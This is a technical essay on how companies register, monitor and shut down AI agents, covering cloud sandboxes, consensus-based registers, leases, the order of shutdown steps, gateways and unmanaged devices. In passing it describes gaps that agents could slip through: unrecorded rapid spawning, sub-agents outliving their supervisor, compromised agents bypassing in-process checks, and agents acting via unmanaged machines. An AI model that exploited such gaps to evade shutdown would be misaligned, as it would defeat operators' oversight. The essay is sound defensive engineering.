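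Events can accumulate while the function is disabled. According to AWS, its storage service may keep rejected events and retry them for 24 hours, and some data streams also keep events that long. If an operator disables the invoice agent at two o'clock because customers have emailed it hostile instructions, and re-enables it at six, the agent may start by processing the same emails. Someone has to remove or inspect the waiting events before re-enabling the function.

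Durable functions can pause and continue later. Each run still has a time limit, but the whole task can last up to a year. An agent might prepare a payment, wait three weeks for a manager's approval and then send it. While it waits, it does not count as a run in progress, so an operator could see the number of runs fall to zero and wrongly conclude that no work remains. Setting the limit on simultaneous runs to zero presumably prevents the agent from resuming, but the task may continue once someone removes the limit, so the operator has to cancel it separately.

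AWS also offers a plug-in that produces one record for each complete task, because a task can span many runs and the log of a single run shows only part of it. Developers have to add the plug-in to their code, so a company that wants these records for every durable agent should require the plug-in for registration.

For an emergency stop, a record of the function is usually enough, because disabling the function prevents all its future runs. It is not enough if the operator wants to end one run without stopping the others. Suppose a hostile email has misled the agent in one of five invoice runs in progress. Disabling the function by setting its concurrency limit to zero blocks new work for every customer and may still let that run finish.

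Invocation logs are more useful afterwards. Lambda records the start and end of each run in the function's log, with a request number that identifies the run. If the harness also logs the agent's record number and the task, an investigator can work out which run contacted which customer, even if no one registered the runs in advance.

### Agents with a separate environment for each session

Some services give each user or agent session its own short-lived machine. AWS (2026) introduced one such service, Lambda MicroVMs, in June for running code that users or AI models have written. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* shows how it works.

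1. A developer uploads the program, and Lambda builds an image from it.
2. For each session, an application asks Lambda to start a MicroVM from that image. The request can also specify the account it will run under and when it should suspend.
3. Lambda assigns the MicroVM a unique identifier and a web address.
4. The application sends the user's requests to that address.

The company requests each MicroVM explicitly and can end it by its identifier, so an operator can stop one session without affecting the rest. This makes it practical to register sessions as well as images. A single service could start all MicroVMs. It would first check the image's record, then add an entry with the new identifier, the user and the time. Like the provisioning service for virtual machines, it should write the entry before asking Lambda to start the session.

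Sessions can also be idle for long periods. In AWS's example, a MicroVM suspends after 15 minutes without activity and resumes on the next request, with its memory and disk unchanged. An operator has to include idle sessions in a shutdown, as with Kubernetes workloads reduced to zero pods, and should end them instead of suspending them. A MicroVM lasts at most eight hours, including suspended time, so one the operator misses will end by itself.

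The identifier is less useful if the harness runs elsewhere, as in Anthropic's hosted service, because the agent can then request a new sandbox. A company that builds a similar system on MicroVMs should therefore record the session, the harness and the current MicroVM together, and stop the harness first.

Each MicroVM also runs a complete Linux system, so code inside it can start several agents under one identifier. They all stop when the MicroVM does, but any work they have started elsewhere can continue. InfoQ (2026) reports that customers can choose whether a MicroVM connects to the public internet or to their own private network. A session that needs only the company's accounting system should have no internet access, so that it has fewer ways to start work that continues after the session ends.

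## Registering agents that spawn other agents quickly

An agent that can start others may create them faster than the register can list them. Suppose the invoice agent finds 3,000 overdue accounts and spawns one agent for each, 50 a second for a minute. All 3,000 run the same program with the same instructions, so a single record could describe them. But an operator who wants to stop one that is threatening a customer needs a record of that particular copy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such a copy, with its own history, tools and memory, an "agent instance" and compares it to a numbered process in an operating system.

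At 50 starts a second, even a short delay in writing records breaks the timing condition and leaves many running agents off the list.

### Synchronous and eventually consistent registration

With synchronous registration, an agent starts only after the register has stored its record. With eventually consistent registration, the agent starts at once and its record appears later, or appears on some copies of the register before others. An operator reading a copy that is 30 seconds behind can't see the most recent 30 seconds of records, just as if the register received every record 30 seconds late.

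A register on a single server would be lost if that server failed, so companies keep several copies, which have to agree on which records exist. etcd, the database where Kubernetes saves approved requests, uses an algorithm called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes how Raft handles a change such as a new record.

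1. The servers elect a leader, which handles all requests.
2. The leader adds the record to its log, an ordered list of changes, and sends it to the other servers.
3. Once a majority of the servers have stored the record, the leader confirms it to whoever sent it.
4. If the leader fails, the remaining servers elect another. A server won't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own.

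With five servers, a majority is three. Any two groups of three share at least one server, and that server won't vote for a candidate that lacks a confirmed record. A new leader therefore has every confirmed record, and the register keeps working after losing any two servers.

An operator may not see a record even after it is safely stored. According to etcd's documentation, an ordinary read returns the latest confirmed data, but a program can choose a faster kind of read that may return out-of-date data. A program can also ask etcd to send it each change. These notices usually arrive within about 10 milliseconds, but there is no upper limit on the delay, and in an unhealthy cluster they might never arrive. A dashboard that relies on them can therefore be out of date even if every agent waited for its record to be stored before starting.

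Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, found in 2014 that ordinary reads in an early version of etcd, 0.4.1, could also return old data by default, because a leader answered without checking whether a newer one had replaced it. An operator should make sure the emergency list comes from a read that returns the latest data.

### How many agents run before their records appear

If agents start at a steady rate of r per second and each record appears L seconds after its agent starts, the agents without records are those that started in the last L seconds. There are about r × L of them, provided that agents run for longer than L seconds. With 50 starts per second and a 30-second delay, about 1,500 running agents have no record.

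Agents that run for less than L seconds finish before their records appear. If each runs for 10 seconds, about 500 are running at any moment, and every agent shown in the register has already finished.

Few companies publish how often their agents start. Anthropic said in September that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its main internal platform (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*). If each ran for ten minutes, about 50 would start every second, and a 30-second delay in listing new agents would leave about 1,500 of the 30,000, or 5 percent, off the list. If each ran for an hour, the same delay would leave off only about 250.

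Other systems start workloads much faster. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google starts four billion containers a week, or about 6,600 a second on average. A 30-second delay in recording them would leave about 198,000 unrecorded if they all lasted that long. Many probably don't, and Google doesn't say how many contain agents. The app-building company Lovable says in a testimonial for Google Cloud that it can scale to hundreds of sandboxes a second. At 300 a second, the same delay would leave 9,000 unrecorded.

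The gap is worse when agents spawn agents that spawn more. If the number of running agents doubles every d seconds and none stop, the register lists only those that were running L seconds ago. They are a fraction 2^(−L/d) of the current number, so the share without records is 1 − 2^(−L/d).

| Delay before a record appears | Share unrecorded if numbers double every 10 seconds | Share unrecorded if numbers double every minute |
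|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 10.9% |
| 30 seconds | 87.5% | 29.3% |
| 60 seconds | 98.4% | 50% |

Suppose a faulty instruction makes an agent and each of its descendants spawn one new agent every 10 seconds, so the total doubles each time. After two minutes there are 4,096 agents, but a register that runs 30 seconds behind lists only 512. If the operator stops all 512 at once, the other 3,584 grow back to 4,096 in about two seconds.

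Such growth can't last long. *Building the largest known Kubernetes cluster* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) describes an experiment on Google's hosted Kubernetes service that sustained up to 1,000 new pods a second on 130,000 nodes. Agents that double in number every 10 seconds would reach that rate at about 14,400 agents, a little over two minutes after the first one started. An ordinary company would probably run out of machines or money sooner. But operators most need the register during an emergency shutdown, and one of the most likely reasons for a shutdown is a runaway burst, when the register is least complete.

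### Writing the record before or after the start

A gate may crash between recording an agent and letting it start. If the gate writes the record first, the crash can leave an unused entry, and if it starts the agent first, the crash can leave an unrecorded agent. The provisioning service for virtual machines has the same problem.

A missing entry is worse than an unused one, because an agent can keep running after everyone believes the shutdown is over, and no one could find the mistake by checking the register. With an unused entry, an operator only tries to stop an agent that never started.

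etcd's documentation warns that if a request times out, as it may when the network fails, the sender may not know whether the database stored the change. If this happens while the gate is registering an agent, the gate should keep the agent waiting and retry with the same agent number, so that the retry can't create a second record. It should let the agent start only after the register confirms the record.

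Unused entries can still become a nuisance. At 50 starts a second, a 1 percent failure rate leaves 43,200 unused entries a day. In an emergency, an entry for an agent that never started looks much like one for an agent on a machine that has lost its network connection, so the operator can't ignore either.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a lifecycle in which an agent is registered, active, suspended or retired. An entry that has been "registered" for a day without becoming "active" probably belongs to an agent that never started. But the change to "active" is a separate write that can also fail, so a running agent may still be marked "registered". During a shutdown, the operator should therefore try to stop the agents marked "registered" as well.

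A program that clears out old records also has to make sure that no pod starts after its record is deleted. Suppose a pod waits three hours for a free machine, but the program deletes its record after two. The pod then starts without a record. To prevent this, the program should cancel the waiting pod before retiring its record.

### What it costs to wait for the register

Synchronous registration slows every start. According to etcd's *Performance*, a request takes at least one network round trip between the servers plus the time to save the change to disk. A round trip takes up to several hundred microseconds inside a data centre, about 50 milliseconds within the United States and up to 400 milliseconds between continents.

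A parent that waits for each record before requesting the next can start at most 20 children a second if the register's servers are 50 milliseconds apart, and two or three if they are 400 milliseconds apart. In etcd's own test within one data centre, a single client sending one change at a time completed 583 changes a second.

The parent can send many requests at once, and the limit then depends on the register's total capacity. In the same test, 1,000 clients made 44,000 to 50,000 changes a second, each taking 20 to 22 milliseconds. The test used an old version of etcd and values of only 256 bytes, which is short for a record with an owner, a purpose and a list of tools. Even so, it suggests that capacity need not be an obstacle for most companies. At Google's average rate, a register that made three changes for each container, to mark it registered, active and retired, would need about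 20,000 changes a second, though peaks would be higher.

How noticeable the registration delay is depends on how the agent starts. In Massri and Różacki's experiment, the slowest 1 percent of pods that served user requests took about 10 seconds or more to start, so another 20 milliseconds for registration would make little difference. The delay would matter more to a program that can start an agent in a millisecond, but the agent's first call to a model would often take much longer than registration.

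Anthropic already accepts longer waits for a different check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that every agent action on the platform passes through a monitor before it happens, usually within seconds. Anthropic counted more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 370 a second. The figures are the company's own, and the monitor examines what agents do but doesn't register them. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that a check before each start is impractical at 50 starts a second.

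The more serious drawback is that new agents depend on the register to start. If three of its five servers fail, the remaining two can't confirm a new record, and no agent can start anywhere that uses the register. Existing agents keep running, but a parent halfway through a job has to wait or do the remaining work itself. If the gate fails open during the outage, agents can start without a confirmed record, which synchronous registration was meant to prevent.

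A company with offices on several continents could run a separate register in each region. Agents would then wait only for nearby servers, and a failure would affect only one region. But an operator who wanted to stop every agent would have to read all the registers, and an agent that spawned a child in another region would need a record there.

### Approving children in blocks

A parent can often estimate how many children it will need, so it can request 100 records at once. A gate on its own machine can then assign each child an unused number without contacting the register again. All 100 records exist before the first child starts, so the timing condition still holds. The invoice agent would need 30 requests instead of 3,000, and it could keep working through a short outage if it had numbers left.

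Kubernetes users already approve computing capacity this way. In Massri and Różacki's experiment, the Kueue add-on checked each job as a whole against quotas, then admitted all of its pods together or none of them. One group of 650 jobs contained 65,000 pods, so each decision covered 100 pods.

Records written in advance contain less information than those written when an agent starts. They can specify the program, the tools and the owner, but not the machine each child will run on or a task the parent hasn't yet chosen. The local gate should attach the record's number to the child's workload so that an operator can search for it, and send the missing details to the register afterwards. The gate must also use each number only once, or two agents could share a record.

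### Quotas held by the parent

A company may instead let a parent start up to a fixed number of children and record them later. This breaks the timing condition, but it limits how many children can be missing from the register. If a parent is allowed 20 children and the register shows 14, the operator knows that at most six are missing.

The company has to divide such a quota among descendants rather than copy it to each one. If every agent may start ten others, and the tree may extend three levels below the first agent, there can be 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants. If the first agent instead has 100 permissions to start agents, and its descendants can spawn only with permissions their parents give up, there can be at most 100 descendants at once, however deep the tree.

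*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend and improve themselves, lends budgets in this way. The harness refuses a loan larger than the parent's remaining budget, and the loan returns to the parent when the child retires. Before each spawn, the harness also rereads the parent's permissions and refuses a child that requests permissions the parent lacks. Some parents can start only children that end when the call that started them returns, so a forgotten child can't keep running. The permission limit covers the whole tree of agents, but the budget limit covers only one batch of loans at a time, so a company that wanted to cap the total budget would need another check.

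The tree also helps operators stop agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running unseen after their supervisor agent is terminated, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. In *L3M*, retiring an agent retires all its descendants. This would let an operator stop a child whose record hadn't yet arrived by stopping its recorded parent, provided the platform tracks which agent started which.

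*AgentKernel* (2026) treats spawning as a request to an operating system. It also limits the depth of the tree of agents and prevents a child's credentials from outlasting its parent's. Revoking a parent's credentials invalidates those of every descendant, but may not end their programs, so a descendant could still finish work that needs no credentials.

### Leases that end a run

An agent's permission to run can also expire unless the register renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed this method for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. The server only has to wait for the lease to run out if it can't reach the holder.

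A program outside the agent would hold a lease of perhaps 30 seconds, renew it every 10 seconds, and kill the agent if a renewal failed. An operator could then stop an agent on an unresponsive machine by refusing to renew the agent's lease. This would also stop an agent whose record is missing, as long as the program runs on that agent's machine and kills any agent without a lease.

When a lease expires, the agent's run should end but its record should stay in place. etcd has built-in leases, but it deletes the attached data when they expire. If a company attached an agent's record to one, a network fault could remove the record while the agent kept working.

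Gray and Cheriton note that leases depend on clocks. A holder whose clock runs slowly will keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. If the clock is 1 percent slow, a 30-second lease lasts 30.3 seconds, so the operator should wait a little longer than the full term before treating the agent as stopped.

Short leases end agents sooner but need more renewals. If 30,000 agents renew every 10 seconds, the register has to handle 3,000 renewals a second. Massri and Różacki needed 13,000 updates a second to maintain leases for 130,000 nodes, and used a Google database instead of etcd. Gray and Cheriton reduce the load by letting one lease cover many files. If each machine had one lease for its 50 agents, the 3,000 renewals a second would fall to 60, but the operator could no longer end a single agent by letting a lease expire, because that would end all 50.

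Leases also make running agents depend on the register, much as hourly certificates do. An outage longer than 30 seconds would stop all 30,000 agents. A company that can't accept this could use longer leases for agents that can do little harm and short ones for those that move money.

### The order of steps in a shutdown

Suppose an operator copies the list of agents at two o'clock, begins stopping them, and blocks new registrations a minute later. If 50 agents start every second, 3,000 registered agents will be missing from the operator's copy. Even a perfect register can't prevent this if the operator copies it before blocking new registrations.

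The operator should instead take the steps in this order.

1. Close the register to new records, and cancel unused blocks and quotas.
2. Cancel starts that already have a record but haven't finished.
3. Read the list, using a read that returns the latest data.
4. Stop every agent on the list and anything that would restart it.
5. Wait for any remaining leases to expire, then search for agents that are still running.
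6. Reopen the register only after fixing the cause.

With etcd, the company can close the register at an exact point. Each registration can be a single transaction that stores a record only if a setting is "open", and the operator closes the register by changing that setting. Because etcd applies all changes in a single order, every registration made before the closing appears in the list the operator then reads, and any later attempt fails.

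With eventually consistent registration, the operator has to wait for late records to arrive after new starts end. If the delay has no upper limit, nobody can say when the list is complete. Blocks of numbers cause a similar problem, because a local gate that has lost its connection can still hand out the numbers it holds. If each block has a lease, the operator at least knows how long to wait.

Gray and Cheriton's file server follows the same order. When someone wants to change a file, the server grants no new leases on it until the old ones have ended. Otherwise new holders could keep arriving and the change might wait forever. A shutdown could fail to finish for the same reason. Massri and Różacki's cluster removed 39,000 pods in 93 seconds, or about 420 a second, to make room for more important work, and it could create up to 1,000 a second. If agents kept spawning at the higher rate while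 the operator stopped them at the lower one, their number would grow by almost 600 a second.

Closing the register before stopping any agents also keeps parents from replacing stopped children. A parent may treat a stopped child as crashed and request a replacement, but the gate will refuse it, so the operator doesn't have to work out which agents to stop first.

Closing the register is also much easier to reverse than stopping agents, because running agents continue and new ones wait until it reopens. An operator who sees the number of agents doubling can therefore close the register immediately and take a few minutes to decide whether to stop any agents.

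## Gateways that require a registered identity for model and tool calls

Closing the register stops new agents only on platforms that check it. An analyst can still start an agent's harness on a server that doesn't check the register, but the harness does little until a model chooses its actions and tools carry them out. A company can therefore let the harness start but require its model and tool calls to pass through a gateway, a server that refuses calls made without a registered identity.

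A gateway has to cover every route to a model or an important tool. There may be far fewer of these than ways to start an agent, all of which a gate on starts has to cover. For example, a company with 800 servers might use three model vendors and one accounting system.

The resulting claim is weaker because it covers only agents that use the gateway. An unregistered agent can still run a model on its own machine, or sit idle while the gateway refuses its calls. On the other hand, an operator can cut an agent off at its next call by withdrawing its permission, although work the agent has already handed over, such as a scheduled email, may still go ahead.

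A gateway that refuses calls can also prevent an agent from starting. Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* warns that an agent that needs access to a model may fail to deploy if the gateway doesn't allow it.

### One tool call through Google's gateway

Google's system has three main parts. Agent Identity gives each agent a credential, Agent Registry lists approved agents and tools, and Agent Gateway checks the traffic. In a Google tutorial, an agent answers questions about a database of disc jockeys. When a user asks how many it lists, the agent calls a Gemini model, queries Google's BigQuery data service, and returns the result to the model. The agent reaches BigQuery through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

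The model calls and the tool calls all pass through the gateway. The call to BigQuery goes through these steps.

1. Google's runtime routes the call to the gateway, and the agent authenticates with its SPIFFE ID, a standard form of name for a running program.
2. The gateway looks up BigQuery's MCP server in the registry.
3. The gateway asks Identity-Aware Proxy, Google's access-checking service, whether this agent has permission to reach that registry entry.
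4. If the company has set up content filters, they inspect the call for problems such as hostile instructions or leaked data.
5. The gateway forwards the call or returns error 403. BigQuery then applies its own permissions, so an agent that can reach BigQuery can't necessarily read every table.
6. The gateway logs the time, the destination and the decision.

Google's pages differ on the order of steps 2 and 3. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* puts the permission check first. According to *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the gateway blocks calls to unregistered destinations before they reach Identity-Aware Proxy, so the proxy's audit log doesn't record them. An operator would therefore need to look for refused calls in the gateway's own log. Those refusals can also reveal agents that nobody knew about.

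The lookup in step 2 checks the destination, not the agent making the call. The disc-jockey tutorial says the gateway also denies calls from unregistered sources. But the overview describes the registry as a directory of approved destinations, and the sequence it gives does not include a lookup of the caller's record. A company that relies on the gateway to enforce registration should test it with a harmless agent that has an identity but no record.

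Unregistered agents should be rare on Agent Runtime, Google's service for running agents, because Google registers agents there automatically. Developers can't forget to register an agent, but agents that nobody approved are registered too. The tutorial's sample entry contains the agent's name, description, identity, address and software framework, but no owner. A company that wants an owner on record has to require one before deployment.

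An administrator can also allow an unregistered destination by writing an access policy that names its web address. Anyone reviewing what agents can reach therefore needs to read these policies as well as the registry. Google Cloud recommends registering destinations because that allows separate rules for individual tools.

The gateway covers agents on only two of Google's platforms, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes a limited preview that extends coverage to Kubernetes clusters outside Google Cloud.

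### Settings that weaken the requirement

The gateway can run in a dry-run mode, which logs decisions without blocking anything. Google Cloud sensibly advises companies to use this mode to find out which calls the gateway would block. In Google's second tutorial, a mortgage agent has permission to use only the read-only tools on an email server. During the dry run, it still emails a summary when the user asks for one. After the reader turns on enforcement, the agent reports that it can't send the email.

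The second tutorial also shows an authorization extension, which consults Identity-Aware Proxy, with a one-second time limit. The extension is set to fail open, so a call goes through if the proxy takes longer than a second to answer. The tutorial's enforcement step changes only the dry-run setting, so a company that copied the example could apparently keep a gateway that fails open. The disc-jockey tutorial switches the extension to fail closed when enforcement begins.

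Permissions can be too broad even when enforcement works. The disc-jockey tutorial gives every Agent Runtime identity in the project access to every destination in the registry. The mortgage tutorial grants access to one server at a time, which is safer but takes more upkeep, because each redeployment gives the agent a new identifier and the grants must be repeated. Google says forgetting to repeat them is the most common cause of refused tool calls.

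An agent can also lack an identity of its own. If a developer doesn't select agent identity at deployment, the agent runs under a default service account, which other agents may share. An operator who withdraws that account's access would cut off every agent that uses it. Google Cloud notes that its tool for writing plain-language rules also silently omits an agent without its own identity from the list administrators choose from.

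Google's sample deployment code turns off a setting that prevents agents from sharing tokens. It links to instructions for opting out of Context-Aware Access, which by default ties an agent's credentials to cryptographic proof of who is using them. Without this protection, a stolen token is probably easier to use elsewhere.

A company can write an organization policy that blocks new or updated agents on Agent Runtime unless they use an approved gateway. The policy can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Google's example policy checks which gateway an agent uses but not whether the agent has its own identity, so the company needs a separate check for that. The company also has to replace any agent created before 29 April 2026, because Google can't connect those agents to a gateway. Until the company replaces them, the gateway does not meet the baseline condition.

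### Catalogs and conditions of access

Registration is a condition of access if unregistered agents are refused something they need. Otherwise the register is a catalog, which may be useful but depends on people choosing to register. Several vendors now offer registers for agents.

| Register | Effect of having no entry | Catalog or condition of access? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Registry | The gateway refuses calls, if enforcement is on | Condition, for traffic that uses the gateway |
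| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | A system may refuse the agent, if an access policy requires an agent identity | Condition, where the company has such a policy |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Probably none for agents whose access Microsoft doesn't control | Catalog, for those agents |
| AWS Agent Registry | None, unless another component consults it | Catalog |
| HashiCorp Vault's agent registry | Vault treats the agent as an ordinary program | Catalog that adds limits |

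The entries for Microsoft and AWS come from an analyst's account published in June. Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, reported that Entra Agent ID was in preview for agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The product adds access policies specifically for agents, so an agent's identity there can affect what it can reach. Montenegro considers Entra Agent ID and Agent 365 the most plausible attempt by a large platform to oversee other vendors' agents, but doubts that it will cover Salesforce's agents or custom open-source ones.

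Montenegro describes AWS Agent Registry, in preview since April, as a central catalog of agents, tools and MCP servers, with CloudTrail recording the registry's activity. A company could make registration a condition of access by having a deployment tool or gateway refuse agents that aren't in the registry.

Developers have little reason to register their agents in Vault, because its agent-specific rules apply only to registered agents. By default, HashiCorp adds limits that stop a registered agent from using someone else's permissions to loosen its own restrictions. To make registration a condition of access, a company could have one service create each agent's identity and record together, and let only that service issue credentials to agents. Vault can also keep a record in local storage without copying it to its secondary clusters, so an operator has to know where to look for it.

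### Where the check runs

A company can put the policy check in a library that runs inside the agent's own process. This is fast and needs no extra server, but it is what Kaptein and colleagues call voluntary compliance. The process also contains the keys to the tools, so code running there may be able to use a key without going through the library.

A separate gateway can hold those keys itself, as Anthropic's proxy does for custom tools. An agent that bypasses the check then gains nothing unless it has another key. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, where a separate connector holds the credentials for important actions and must obtain current permission before using them. They state that their design cannot prevent actions that avoid the connector, such as a direct edit to a database.

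Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a set of open-source packages that includes a policy engine for checking agents' actions. Microsoft (2026) calls the engine "the kernel for AI agents" and says it checks 99 percent of actions in under 0.1 milliseconds. In an operating system, the kernel runs separately from ordinary programs, which can't simply skip it. *AgentKernel* argues that the toolkit's engine lacks this separation because it shares a process with the agent, so a compromised agent could change the policy, skip the check or call tools directly.

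This criticism comes from a rival, but the toolkit's documentation seems to describe the design the same way. The paper quotes the documentation as offering "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to the software, reports that the project recommends running agents in separate containers. Containers can isolate agents from each other and from the host machine, but not from a library in the same container. A company can keep the toolkit's fast checks and put the credentials behind a separate gateway.

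AgentKernel keeps each agent's private key in a separate trusted component and sends all access to models, tools and storage through three adapters. Its researchers rate it above the toolkit on most features they compare. They based the ratings on public documentation and code as of May 2026, and nobody audited them independently. They give the toolkit full marks for cryptographic identity, which a component outside the agent's process can issue.

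According to the paper, AgentKernel can run as an embedded library if the agent has no other access to models, tools or storage. An embedded version seems to have the problem the paper criticizes, unless the component with the keys runs elsewhere. AgentKernel's guarantees also depend on the deployer removing every other credential and connection, and its performance and security haven't been tested under realistic workloads.

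### Agent IDs across organizations

A company's gateway can recognize the company's own agents, but an outside supplier or bank needs another way to tell which agent is calling. If a purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier and pays through a bank, the supplier and the bank may each give it a token that works only with their own service, so neither can tell that the other is dealing with the same agent. Chan and colleagues add that such tokens can't link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

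One proposal is an agent ID that works across services. It would contain at least a unique identifier for one agent instance, cryptographically protected against forgery. It could also link to two other kinds of information.

- Identity binding connects the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only when someone has a legal reason to ask.
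- Certification provides claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much human review it gets, along with a way to check and revoke them.

If the purchasing agent started placing fraudulent orders, its owner could give the agent's ID to the supplier and the bank. Both could then refuse that agent on their own systems, which the company's gateway doesn't control, while still serving the company's other agents.

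Adoption is difficult because an ID is useful only if other organizations recognize it. A service that deals only with agents could require one, but most websites also serve people and ordinary programs, which have no agent ID, so an unregistered agent could pose as either. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, perhaps with higher usage limits to encourage agents to use them. As a stopgap, a site could use tests to distinguish agents from people, though existing tests are unreliable.

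IDs also create risks. Someone could steal an ID and use it, and a leaked log of an ID's activity could help attackers choose a target and learn which sites to plant hostile instructions on. Certificates can mislead too. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and Chan and colleagues cite research that found certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A supplier should therefore find out who issued an agent's certificate and what the issuer checked.

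*AgentKernel* proposes limiting permissions when agents from two companies work together. Each agent's trusted component verifies the other agent's identity, and the session allows only what both agents' limits permit. If one agent may read and change orders while the other may only read them, the session is read-only. Both companies must trust a registry that issues the identities, and anyone who stole its signing key could forge an identity for any agent.

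### Objections to relying on a gateway

Registration doesn't show that anyone authorized a particular action. Montenegro points out that a person often authorizes only a goal and the agent works out the steps, so no record exists of who approved each step. Even an explicit approval can go out of date. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent that handles insurance claims may approve those below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The agent still has a valid identity and permission to use the payment tool, but the claim now needs senior approval.

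The design records the facts behind each approval and rechecks them immediately before the action. In a replay of 42 scripted cases, it identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was built never to recheck approvals, so the test doesn't show whether the design beats a gateway that checks current rules at each call. To shut down an agent, the operator only needs to identify it and block all its calls, without settling who authorized what.

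If ten agents share one key for a model vendor, the vendor's log shows a single caller, and cancelling the key stops all ten. A gateway can solve this by requiring each agent to present its own identity, then adding the vendor's key to the request. The vendor still sees one customer, but the company can tell the agents apart. The company should replace the old key when it installs the gateway, because agents may have kept copies.

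A gateway is also a single point of failure. All Agent Runtime agents in the same Google Cloud project and region must use the same gateway for outgoing calls. If it fails closed, they all lose access to their models and tools at once, even in the middle of a task, whereas a failed startup check doesn't affect agents that are already running. Google's gateway also decrypts the traffic it inspects, so an attacker who controlled it could read what agents send to models and tools. A company can limit both problems by dividing its agents among several projects or regions.

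Sending every agent's calls through one gateway also helps in an emergency, because an operator can block them all there. But the agents keep running and may retry as soon as the gateway reopens, so the operator should stop their processes and cancel any waiting tasks before then.

The last objection is that vendors have commercial reasons to keep their registers separate. Montenegro argues that rivals adopted MCP because none of them lost customers by letting agents connect to tools through a common protocol. But a company that manages all its agents through one vendor's register will find it harder to leave that vendor. On this view, most large companies will always have several incomplete registers.

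As evidence, Montenegro points to two competing standards for checking agents' actions. A group that began at the security company Zenity launched the Agent Control Standard on 27 May. Six days later, Microsoft released its Agent Control Specification, which it presents as an open specification within its toolkit. The two have the same initials but aren't compatible in their details. Two early standards are weak evidence of a permanent split, and Montenegro accepts that regulators could force vendors to cooperate. Methods of proving an agent's identity are already converging, since the major cloud providers support SPIFFE.

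A company can keep its own register without waiting for the vendors. It can copy in the entries from each platform and record how to stop agents there. The copies will lag behind, so in an emergency the operator should also read each vendor's list directly.

Montenegro advises companies to keep reducing the number of ungoverned agents instead of expecting to reach zero, much as shops manage theft. That is a reasonable way to plan a budget, but one remaining agent can make a shutdown fail. He also advises assigning an owner to whatever remains ungoverned, which is more useful here. For each platform the register doesn't cover, the company can name someone who has the access to stop agents there and can be reached at night.

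## Agents on unmanaged computers and in unsanctioned services

A company can name someone to stop the agents on each platform where it has an account, but not on a laptop that an employee bought, because a gate works only on systems whose owner has installed it. Such a laptop is part of the company's unmanaged compute, which means the machines, accounts and services where the company's gates have no effect.

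An agent on an unmanaged computer usually still needs something the company controls, such as customer records or a login, and the company can refuse to provide it. Agents that start on managed machines can also act elsewhere. In tests during 2026, agents reached outside systems without authorization, so a company can't rely on its boundary alone to contain them.

### What the company can still refuse

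If the company can't prevent an agent from starting, it may still be able to affect the agent through limits on data access, filters on the company network, control over payments, and the identity provider, the service that logs employees in to company systems.

| Agent | Data access | Network | Payment | Identity provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a personal laptop | Works, except for files already on the laptop | Works only while the laptop uses the company's network | No effect if the employee pays | Can refuse logins from unmanaged devices |
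| In a private cloud account | Works unless the agent has a valid key | Can refuse connections from unknown addresses | Works for company cards and expense claims | Works for logins, but not for keys issued separately |
| Inside a purchased service | Limits only what the company sends from now on | No effect unless the company blocks the whole service | Works before the company signs or renews | Can lock employees out, but the agent may continue |
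| Using a model that runs locally | Works for company systems | Can block the download, but not later use | No effect if the model is free | Works for company systems, but not for the model |
| Under an employee's own login | Limits the agent only as much as the employee | Can block the model's vendor | No effect if the employee pays | Usually can't tell the agent from the employee |

Suppose a sales analyst copies a customer list to her own laptop on Friday and has an agent email everyone on it. On Monday, the company starts refusing logins from devices it doesn't manage. The agent can no longer read new orders, but it still has Friday's list and can send mail from a private account. The rule would have worked only if the company had introduced it before she copied the list.

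An agent in a private cloud account keeps running after its owner closes the laptop, and perhaps after the owner leaves the company. Disabling the owner's login won't stop an agent that uses a long-lived key to the accounting system. The company can instead issue keys that expire within hours and that only the identity provider can renew. Finance staff can refuse to reimburse the cloud bill, but the bill may arrive a month after the agent started.

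Agents can also appear inside software that the company approved long ago. The tianpan.co blog post *Shadow Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's calls from an approved internal program look like the program's normal traffic, so a list of blocked websites won't reveal it. Three new lines of code may be enough to add an agent, and reviewers check code for bugs rather than agents. For its own programs, the company can have the build system flag any release that starts calling a model, and require an updated record.

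A company can't inspect the code of a service it buys, so it depends on the vendor. A contract can require the vendor to leave new agents off until the customer turns them on, and to provide a way to list and stop them. Some vendors already cooperate with outside registers. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that Agent 365 could manage agents from partners including Zendesk and Egnyte, with no integration work by the customer's IT team.

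Anyone can download the weights of many models and run them on a good laptop. An agent that uses a local model makes no outside model calls for a gateway to refuse, and there is no vendor account to close. On a managed laptop, an allowlist can block the program that runs the model, subject to the usual problem with interpreters. On a personal laptop, short of control through the chip itself, the company can only keep the agent from reaching company data and systems. That doesn't stop the agent from editing spreadsheets already on the laptop, which the employee later uploads as her own work.

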